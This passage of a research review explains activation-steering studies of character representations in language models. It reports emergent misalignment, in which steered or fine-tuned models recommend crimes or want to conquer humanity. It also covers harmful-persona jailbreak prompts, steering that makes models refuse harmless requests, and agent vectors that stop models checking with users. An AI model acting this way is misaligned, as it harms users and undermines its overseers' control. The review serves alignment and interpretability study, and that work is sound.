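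Bigelow and colleagues derive the shift in log-odds that steering causes from the linear representation hypothesis, on the assumption that a simple classifier can read the belief off the concept's direction. The shift is then the same whatever the text says. Examples in the prompt work on the same quantity, as evidence for the concept. With α for the steering strength and N for the number of examples in the prompt that show the behaviour, the account becomes

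log-odds = aα + b + gN^k

b is the model's starting log-odds, and a, g and k are constants the researchers fit to the model's behaviour. The exponent k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. With b = −4, g = 1 and k = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples for the character to reach a probability of 50%, since √16 = 4. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the model needs only 4 examples.

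They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples. The main personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism, each with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The formula predicted how many examples were needed before the model adopted the persona, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. A vector can therefore substitute for examples in the prompt, as expected if both change the model's estimate of who is speaking.

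The account allows only two options for each concept, the persona or its absence, and it describes averages better than single replies. It also fails at very large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. The formula predicts that lying and cruelty rise together in open conversation, but these experiments didn't measure that because they offered only fixed answers.

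### A subspace that exists before the bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a natural place to look for many behaviours changing together. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. When they trained a model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, most of this effect disappeared. The first model had apparently learned something about the kind of author who writes such code for an unsuspecting user.

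*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether a representation of that author exists before any fine-tuning. The model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first wrote a reply under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran the same reply through the model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the reply is the same in both runs, the difference in activations reflects only who is supposed to be speaking.

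Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, extreme sports and code. For each domain, the four directions that best summarised the differences formed a subspace within the model's 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf then measured how much the four subspaces overlapped, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.513, while random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.00078 (4/5,120).

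The ratio of 657 between these figures is less impressive than it sounds, because a random subspace is a weak comparison. Almost any consistent instruction will move a model's activations in similar ways across topics. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf built in the same way, overlapped across domains even more, at 0.801. The shared persona subspace's low overlap with the shared subspaces for style (0.182) and topic (0.097) is more informative, because it shows that the persona subspace is mostly separate from both.

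Interventions give stronger evidence. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow domain, with and without removing the persona subspace throughout training. A judge model scored replies to other questions from 0 to 100, and a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of replies were misaligned, compared with none when the subspace was removed during training. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%.

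Nadaf then did the reverse, adding the persona subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. At five increasing strengths, the share of misaligned replies was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of replies stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. At the highest strength, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. This is ordinary activation steering, and it produced a broad disposition using only a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, with no examples of broadly bad behaviour.

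These results come from one model. Nadaf extracted the subspace after the model's Assistant training, so the study doesn't show whether the subspace formed during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found early persona vectors, which suggests that it could have.

Removing the subspace also destroyed the narrow behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to teach, as the model's score for giving bad advice in its own domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention might have removed a shared malicious disposition, or it might have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, including a reckless adviser. Nadaf couldn't separate the two, partly because the narrow and broad scores came from the same alignment scale, so anything that raises alignment everywhere lowers the narrow score. The random control had the same number of dimensions but didn't carry the same share of the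 activations, so some of the effect could also come from disturbing the model more.

The model can also express the disposition without this subspace. When Nadaf ablated it after fine-tuning, while the model was writing, misalignment fell by only 36%. Subtracting a direction can also have a different effect from removing it. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the training compensating for the steering.

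### Steering a model into broad misalignment

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built their vectors differently, by comparing the original model with a copy fine-tuned on the insecure code. They ran 6,000 coding requests through both models and took the average difference in activations. They added this difference to the original model's activations while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply. The prompts were harmful requests in 16 categories, such as malware and illegal goods, and a reply counted if it was both harmful and coherent.

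On Qwen3.5-27B, the share of replies counted as unsafe rose from 0.32% at steering strength 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5. At strength 5, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count, so the 0% rate doesn't mean that the model had become safe again. Average coherence fell from about 94 at strength 1 to about 4 at strength 5.

At strength 3, the effect appeared on all six models. The table gives the percentage of harmful, coherent replies on one of the two benchmarks. (The strength test had settings of its own, which is presumably why its figure for Qwen3.5-27B at strength 3 is lower.)

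| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32 | 13.42 | 19.81 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00 | 11.50 | 18.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 |

In the last two rows, fine-tuning didn't make Gemma or Llama more harmful on this benchmark, but adding the resulting change in their activations at three times its size did. Fine-tuning had moved the models towards the character, but not far enough for it to show, as an S-shaped response to belief would predict. The steered replies also contained much less irrelevant talk of code than the fine-tuned models' replies. On Qwen3.5-27B, the average score for such talk was 11 out of 100 with steering and 40 after fine-tuning. The vector therefore seems to have captured the broad disposition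 better than the narrow lesson about code.

Cao and colleagues report that vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. A single direction did not account for all of the harmful vector's effect. When they kept only part of that vector's structure, harmfulness rose quickly as they increased the number of dimensions to four, and levelled off at ten.

These vectors came from a model that had been trained to misbehave, so they are weaker evidence than Nadaf's that the disposition was already present in the original model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features, which exist independently of the bad training data, although the researchers used misaligned models to choose which features to test. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a feature that is active on attempts to talk a chatbot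 into an "evil" mode. Strengthening this feature alone made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers.

About a fifth of the features Vetter and colleagues selected produced misalignment, while randomly chosen ones almost never did, with average rates of 0.2% or less. Features in Llama and Qwen were less effective than those in the two Gemma models. The rates aren't comparable with Cao's, because Vetter and colleagues used eight open-ended questions instead of harmful requests.

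Sixteen categories of harmful request cover many topics but only one task, answering a harmful request. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples from one of three topics (medicine, finance, sports) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique, summarising), then tested every combination. Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. It also spread between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. A request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little room for malice anyway. These results come from fine-tuning, but they suggest that a steering vector tested only on harmful requests, or only on requests for advice, may look broader than it is.

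Further evidence suggests that separate narrow lessons act through shared parts of the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned replies from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads did much less. The test used only nine prompts. The misalignment that remained, particularly in the medical version, must have come through other parts of the model.

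### A space of characters and its main axis

If models represent characters in a common way, it should be possible to map them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) chose 275 roles, from gamers and editors to oracles and hive minds. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each role, under five different instructions, and discarded the replies that didn't fit the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differ most.

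Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between roles, although the activations have thousands of dimensions. A vector therefore has to set only a small number of coordinates to move a model most of the way from one character to another. But each role vector is an average over many replies, so these directions describe how the average bard differs from the average lawyer, not how a lawyer's behaviour changes between a client and an opponent.

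The largest direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures lay towards one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators towards the other. The default Assistant was further towards the consultants' end than nearly all of the roles, but near the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the role vectors.

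Steering along this axis had several effects at once. The researchers asked models to play roles such as economist or debugger and asked them who they were. Unsteered models usually said they were language models. When steered moderately away from the Assistant, Qwen 3 32B said it was born in São Paulo or gave itself a human name and a decade of work experience. Llama and Gemma more often invented names for non-human entities. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose whatever their role.

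Steering models towards the Assistant considerably reduced harmful replies to prompts that asked them to adopt a harmful persona, mostly without causing refusals. The researchers used 1,100 of these prompts, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the unsteered models. When told to play an "eco-extremist" and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the unsteered Llama suggested vandalism, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

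The axis exists before a model is trained to be an Assistant. When Lu and colleagues added it to base models, which have had no such training, the models completed "My job is to" more often with the work of a therapist or consultant and less often with a religious purpose. The trained Assistant's position on the axis seems to come from helpful human professionals in the pretraining text.

A single axis is not enough to specify a character, though. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful replies at only 0.39 to 0.52. Moving away from the Assistant makes other characters possible without determining which of them will appear. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that the reckless–cautious subspace partly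 overlapped with the Assistant direction (cosine similarity 0.565), but ablating only the part that didn't overlap still prevented all misalignment.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model in character, with a method they call activation capping. With v for the axis and τ for a threshold, it replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 2. An activation with h · v = 5 is already on the Assistant's side of the threshold, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h · v is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, and the formula adds 1.5 times v, which brings the activation up to the threshold. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount. Because capping changes only activations below the threshold, it can counter a gradual drift away from the Assistant in a long conversation while leaving ordinary replies alone.

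Capping was useful only when it acted on several neighbouring layers, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. With the best settings, it cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings based on these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

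### Which facets arrive

A misalignment rate counts bad replies without separating them by kind. Moskvoretskii and colleagues separated them for "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. For evil, they used four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Instrumental evil is harm as a means to an end, such as stealing for money. Threatened egotism is an attack on someone who has challenged the attacker. Idealism is harm in the name of a moral cause, and sadism is harm for pleasure.

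A judge model labelled the texts used to build the evil vector. Threatened egotism and idealism were rare at every stage of pretraining, while sadism became more common early on. Of the three facets of sycophancy studied (validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism and accepting a false premise), emotional validation was rare. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to their own prompts. One prompt describes a man called Alex who coldly plans the suffering of others, and another text includes a question about what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. That description fits a schemer better than someone driven by idealism or threatened egotism.

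A facet that is rare in the contrast set can still appear in the steered text. The same study built three evil vectors from different kinds of writing: descriptions of Alex, dialogues he takes part in, and short stories. Instrumental evil was the most common kind among the clearly evil steered replies for all three vectors. The description vector produced more threatened egotism than the others, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and almost no sadism. On a second model, Apertus-8B, the dialogue vector made sadism more prominent, so the mixture depends on both the model and the contrast set.

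The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised evil scores on the others' test questions. Perhaps the model represents several villains who have something in common, and each contrast set raises the odds of a different mixture of them. This is consistent with what Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, where their three strongest features led to different answers to the same prompt. One made the model declare that the whole world should worship it, another made it produce rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and the third made it call for collective mobilisation.

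A vector for a trait may also leave out most of what a persona involves. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found that empathy needs several directions. It also measured how far a persona prompt moved the activations in three models. The subspace of three empathy directions accounted for only 2.6% to 3.1% of that movement (by squared length), though this is far more than a random subspace would capture.

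The direction for a character can also differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a separate Assistant vector for each language. The vectors for languages with plenty of training text had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the English one, while those for languages with little text had a similarity of 0.713 and were about half as long as the vectors for the well-resourced languages. Steering with an English vector may therefore produce less of the character in a language the model knows less well.

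### A whole character or a caricature

Steering a model towards cruelty could make it play a believable cruel character, who can be charming when it suits their purposes, or a caricature who is cruel in every line. A judge model would give both high trait scores, and the evidence on which one steering produces is mixed.

Some of the evidence suggests that steering a model towards evil produces a caricature. To find out where their evil features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the passages that activated them most, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. The strongest feature made the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and propose cruel plans in cynical language, sometimes with a note that the plans were hypothetical. If a model's representation of evil comes largely from stories about villains, then raising the probability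 it assigns to an evil character speaking will make it write like a fictional villain.

Steering strength accounts for part of the problem. At log-odds of 4, the model already gives the character a probability of 98%, and at 8 it gives 99.97%. Stronger steering can hardly raise that probability, but it continues to push the activations away from any that occurred in training. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when they steered towards an extreme persona than when they steered away from it. For most personas, scores on a standard knowledge test changed by less than half a percentage point, even at strengths where the writing had become incoherent.

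Intermediate strengths don't always give an intermediate character either. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steered a model in a straight line from a conflict-averse paediatrician to a combative trial lawyer, and asked it how to respond to public criticism from a colleague. Halfway along, the model offered to "both appreciate and challenge the criticism". This pair is an extreme case, because the paper estimates that the model's own representations follow a path between the two that is far from straight. But it suggests that steering in a straight line can take a model through regions where it doesn't portray a consistent character.

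Nadaf's experiment is the best evidence that one vector can capture a whole character. The contrast set mentioned only recklessness and caution, and its texts were identical under both framings, so the vector could not have copied a villain's phrases from them. It still produced misaligned answers to a wide range of questions, and nearly all the answers were coherent. However, Nadaf's alignment score doesn't distinguish a model that gives the same speech about power in reply to every question from one that lies to one user and belittles another. Cao and colleagues reported a separate rate for each category of harmful request, but the user's request determines the category, so these rates reveal little about which facets of malice the model shows unprompted.

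At moderate strength, a vector probably activates a character with several behaviours, and the later layers adapt those behaviours to the conversation. However, the character is the model's own version of the trait, and the contrast set influences which version appears. Someone who builds an "evil" vector from stories about schemers will probably get a schemer, and a monitor tuned to that vector might not recognise a zealot.

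## When different vectors produce the same change

A steering vector for one trait can change many behaviours, because the later layers adapt the new character to each situation. Vectors for different traits can also all change the same behaviour. Suppose a developer builds one vector to make an assistant cautious and another to make it obedient. Each raises the score for its own trait, so both seem to work. But both may only make the assistant check with the user before acting, which the judge counts as caution in one test and obedience in the other. Scoring every vector on every trait, rather than only on its own, can reveal this overlap. Experiments on refusal, software agents and sycophancy have found overlaps of this kind.

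### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chatbots decline requests for many reasons. A request may be harmful, leave out information the model needs, or call for something a text model can't do, such as listening to a recording. Earlier research, mostly using harmful requests, had traced refusal to a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) checked whether other refusals share that direction. They sorted prompts from four public datasets into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a human being. For each category, they computed the difference in means between 32 such prompts and 32 harmless ones.

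On Gemma 2 9B, pairs of the 11 directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crimes were nearly the same (0.92), while the direction for incomplete requests was roughly perpendicular (−0.06) to one from a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since directions computed from different prompts of the same category had similarities above 0.95. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing information or abilities.

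Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At a steering strength of 100, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Results on a Llama and a Qwen model were similar, with a few exceptions. For example, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they started.

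At a strength of 30, Gemma refused at least 91% of the harmful prompts with every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ. Its refusals of harmless prompts, however, ranged from 38% to 82%. Much of this spread reflects how much strength each direction needs to take effect. At a strength of 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma refuse 100% of the harmful prompts and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for crimes gave almost the same rates, 98% and 66%, at a strength of 30. These two vectors seem to move the model along the same trade-off between warranted and unwarranted refusals.

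The directions did differ in how the model refused. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, one direction made Gemma reply that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world, and another made it reply that stealing is illegal and immoral. A judge model sorted the refusals by reason. With the direction for humanizing requests (those that treat the model as human), all of Gemma's refusals were about its own nature or abilities. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the questions as unclear, although they were harmful and clear. The effect was weaker on the other two models, where the direction for humanizing requests mostly produced ordinary safety refusals.

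The categories also differ in subject matter, so a direction might carry the topic of its prompts as well as the reason for refusing. To separate the two, Joad and colleagues rewrote the harmful prompts as requests for things the model can't do, kept the topics the same, and built a new direction from them. Steering along it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Directions from three rewrites of other kinds of request into harmful ones had smaller effects (from 26 to between 30 and 33), and those from two further rewrites had none. The direction therefore carries the reason for refusing to some extent, even when the topic stays the same.

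### A shared core and specialised features

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For every category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. Many features ranked high in all the categories, and a smaller number were specific to one or a few. The shared features push the model towards refusing, while the specialised ones influence how it refuses.

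A toy example shows how different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first determines whether the model refuses and the other two determine the style of the refusal. A direction for harmful requests might be (3, 3, 0) and one for impossible requests (3, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 9/18, or 0.5, which is typical of the real directions. Adding either one raises the first number by 3, so both make a refusal equally likely, but the harmful direction leads the model to object on moral grounds and the impossible direction leads it to say it lacks the ability.

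The steering evidence supports the idea of a core. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features in each category and steered with the average. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, as they had with the original directions, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

The evidence for the size of the core looks less reliable. At layer 20, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. The paper reports that all 11 categories share 893, which can't be right because the two least similar lists share only 767. Lists of 1,000 may also be too long. Only a few features are active for any one token, so the lower part of each list could contain features that are almost never active, and categories might share these only because they tie in the ranking.

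It's also unclear what the shared features represent. GPT-4 labelled one of them as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for an unsupported medium when given only examples of impossible requests. These features might therefore respond to anything wrong with a request, including harm.

### Several independent directions for refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, had already challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. They used optimisation, rather than averaging activations over a contrast set, to search for directions that control refusal. To count as controlling refusal, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as more of it was added to the model's activations, among other things.

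They found cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more. With the basis vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (2, 1, 0) but not (2, −1, 0). The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusing. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions controlled refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

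The basis vectors are perpendicular, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When they ablated one refusal direction throughout the model, the activations in later layers pointed less strongly along a perpendicular one. Each layer computes its output from the whole activation, so a change along one direction can cause a change along another a few layers later.

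They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that nearly passed. Each additional direction had a weaker effect on refusal, but on a small Gemma model the effects of several directions added up, as one would expect if they worked through different parts of the model.

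This is compatible with the finding that all refusal directions act like a single control, because several independent signals in a model may feed into one decision about whether to refuse. Similarly, a house may have separately wired buttons at the front and back doors that ring the same bell, so disconnecting one leaves the other working. Adding a vector shows only that one signal is enough to affect the decision, whereas the independence test shows whether the signals depend on one another.

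The analogy goes a little beyond the evidence. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, so they couldn't tell whether each corresponds to a different reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues didn't apply the independence test to their 11 categories. Separate evidence suggests that the reasons have different representations. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared questions that models decline because they don't know the answer with questions they decline for safety. At every layer of six models, the activations for these two groups were less similar than those for matched control questions.

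### Five traits of an agent

An agent that works with tools can show its dispositions in many ways, not just in a single reply like a refusal. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five dispositions in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (how bold or cautious the agent is) and deference. For each disposition, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one calling for it and one suppressing it, and trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish them. Yap then converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream and used it as the steering vector.

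The agent worked through 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Each run lasted up to five turns, in which the agent could execute code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user, and it used no tools in 38% of the scenarios.

At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector reduced questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per run and raised the use of other tools from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in the use of other tools had a Cohen's d of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, and a value of 0.8 usually counts as large. At a strength of 5, the agent stopped using tools.

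Yap then tested how every vector affected simple measures of all five traits. The table shows some of the results at a strength of 2, as Cohen's d.

| Vector for | Not asking the user | Using other tools | The vector's own trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | −0.52 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
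| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

All five vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly move one shared tendency, to act alone or to defer to the user. As with refusal, the vectors differed in how they made the agent act. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the agent's tool calls executed code, which it had never done without steering. With the tool-use vector, at a strength of 3, 88% of its calls were web searches.

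The measures make the vectors look more alike than they are. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the agent asks the user nothing, so an agent that does nothing also counts. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration score highest for not asking, but they didn't significantly increase the use of other tools. They seem to have suppressed the agent's activity, as Yap describes it, more than they made the agent independent. Deference is measured as the opposite of autonomy, so the two measures provide only one result. The clearest evidence for a shared tendency comes from the vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference, which reduced questions and also increased other actions.

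Even the deference vector's negative score on its own trait may come from how the trait was measured. Yap's contrast set defines deference as following instructions literally, holding back suggestions and not challenging the user. An agent with this disposition might well ask fewer questions and get on with the task.

### A direction that predicts a trait without producing it

The steering vectors for risk calibration and tool use come from the same layer and the same sparse autoencoder, and are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.065. Their probes recognised the traits in new prompts about equally well, accounting for 79.5% of the variation in the labels for risk calibration and 79.2% for tool use. But the tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, whereas the risk-calibration vector only made it less active.

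Yap concludes that the model represents the difference between bold and cautious prompts along the risk direction but does not use that direction to choose its actions. Any feature that differs between the two sets of prompts, including their wording, can help a probe, and later layers may not use that feature.

Yap may instead have steered too strongly along the risk direction. The risk vector has a length of 22.5 and the autonomy vector 10.6. Yap tried strengths of 1, 2 and 3 for both, so even the weakest push along the risk direction was larger than the push that worked well for autonomy. The tool-use vector was about as long as the risk vector and still worked at a strength of 3, so length alone doesn't explain the failure, but a weaker push might have had a different effect.

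Yap also varied when to add the autonomy vector. Adding it only during generation had no detectable effect (d = 0.02 at a strength of 2), while adding it only while the model processed the prompt gave d = 0.61. The deference vector had a slightly larger effect when added only during the prompt (d = 0.80) than when added throughout (d = 0.76). Yap thinks the choice between asking and acting is made while the model processes the prompt, which would explain why vectors for different traits affect the same choice.

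For autonomy, steering throughout gave d = 1.01, well above the 0.61 from steering the prompt alone, so steering during generation seems to help once the vector has already changed how the model processes the prompt. Yap tested generation-only steering on one trait. Three-quarters of this model's layers are also recurrent, meaning that they condense earlier text into a running state, which may preserve early decisions more firmly than an ordinary transformer would.

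### How perpendicular vectors can have the same effect

Yap's five vectors could share an effect even though their cosine similarities with one another were at most 0.086. Most of these similarities mean little, because they compare vectors from different layers, where the same numbers can represent different things. But even vectors from one layer can be almost perpendicular and still have the same effect. Suppose whether the model asks the user depends only on the first number of an activation. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises that number by 1.

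With thousands of dimensions, vectors have far more room to differ while producing the same change. If two vectors of length 1 each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a shared direction, and nothing else in common, their similarity with each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A developer who saw only the 0.09 would conclude that the vectors were unrelated, even though nearly a third of each one's length lies along the direction that produces the change.

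Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related argument in general form. For a small change v in an activation, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

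The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore produce the same output even though they point in different directions. If J maps at least one direction to zero, there are infinitely many such vectors, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour alone which one is the "real" direction for a trait.

They tested this on two small models and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed how strongly the text showed the trait, with an average d of 0.12 on one model and 0.13 on the other. They also compared the difference-in-means vector with one that followed the main direction of variation in the activations. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by a d of less than 0.27.

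These experiments show less than the mathematics does, because two vectors that both steer weakly would also pass the test. That may be what happened with the two sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (−0.54) but gave similar scores. In a separate test on the Qwen model, adding a perpendicular vector of matching length changed the scores for the next word by 85% to 105% as much as steering did. The trait scores stayed about the same, so a single trait score can also miss differences between vectors.

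### Borrowed vectors for sycophancy

The refusal and agent studies built their vectors from examples of the behaviours the vectors were meant to produce. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors that were not built to target it. It used three role vectors, Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, from the library behind the Assistant Axis, and compared them with a vector built specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

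The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, a user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which agreed with the user. The main measure was the log probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer, so a negative change means less sycophancy. The table also gives the percentage-point change in how often the model chose the agreeing answer.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: log-probability gap | Gemma 2 27B: agreeing answers | Qwen 3 32B: log-probability gap | Qwen 3 32B: agreeing answers |
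|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors (average) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

In the study's headline figures, which use the log-probability gap, the three role vectors averaged 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Counting answers instead gives about 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The Judge vector accounts for most of the drop on Qwen, because it narrowed the gap almost as much as the others but rarely changed which answer was more likely.

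Random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on Qwen, by 0.76 on average, though the effect varied widely between vectors. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect on Qwen may come from disturbing the model. Random vectors did little on Gemma, so the evidence that the role matters is stronger there.

Every role vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the purpose-built vector. Kelkar and colleagues note that this makes the role vectors geometrically separate from it but doesn't show that they work through separate mechanisms. Different characters might all be less inclined to agree with a stranger, so each vector could lead to the same choice in its own way. When steered towards the Skeptic or the Judge, Qwen still answered correctly every time on 16 true-or-false factual claims, so these vectors didn't simply make it contradict everything.

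A role's name doesn't reliably predict what its vector does. Scientist and Contrarian vectors also reduced sycophancy on both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards these roles and Qwen away from them. On Qwen, the Assistant Axis produced the largest reduction (2.41), though it doesn't represent a critical character or any single trait. Similar vectors can also have different effects. On Gemma, the Judge vector was closer to the Peacekeeper vector (0.65) than to the vectors for the other two critical roles, yet the Peacekeeper vector reduced the log-probability gap by only 0.05.

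### Behaviours a model has learned together

In these experiments, nobody knows in advance which behaviours the model connects. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created the connection themselves by training Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviours, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. A third loves owls and acacia trees. After training, the model showed none of these behaviours when asked ordinary questions.

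They then built a steering vector for only one behaviour of each character. Steering towards quantum mechanics made the model express a wish to conquer humanity in up to 90% of its replies. Steering towards the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70%, and steering towards owls made it prefer acacias in up to 60%. The same kind of steering didn't have these effects on a model that hadn't read the documents.

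To test whether the two behaviours were linked only because their vectors were similar, Hahm and colleagues removed from each steering vector the part that lay along the other behaviour's vector. Steering with the resulting perpendicular vector still produced the other behaviour in up to 80% of replies for Quanquer, 60% for Ducky and 70% for the owl lover. The link must therefore arise at least partly in the later layers, which have learned that the two behaviours belong to the same character.

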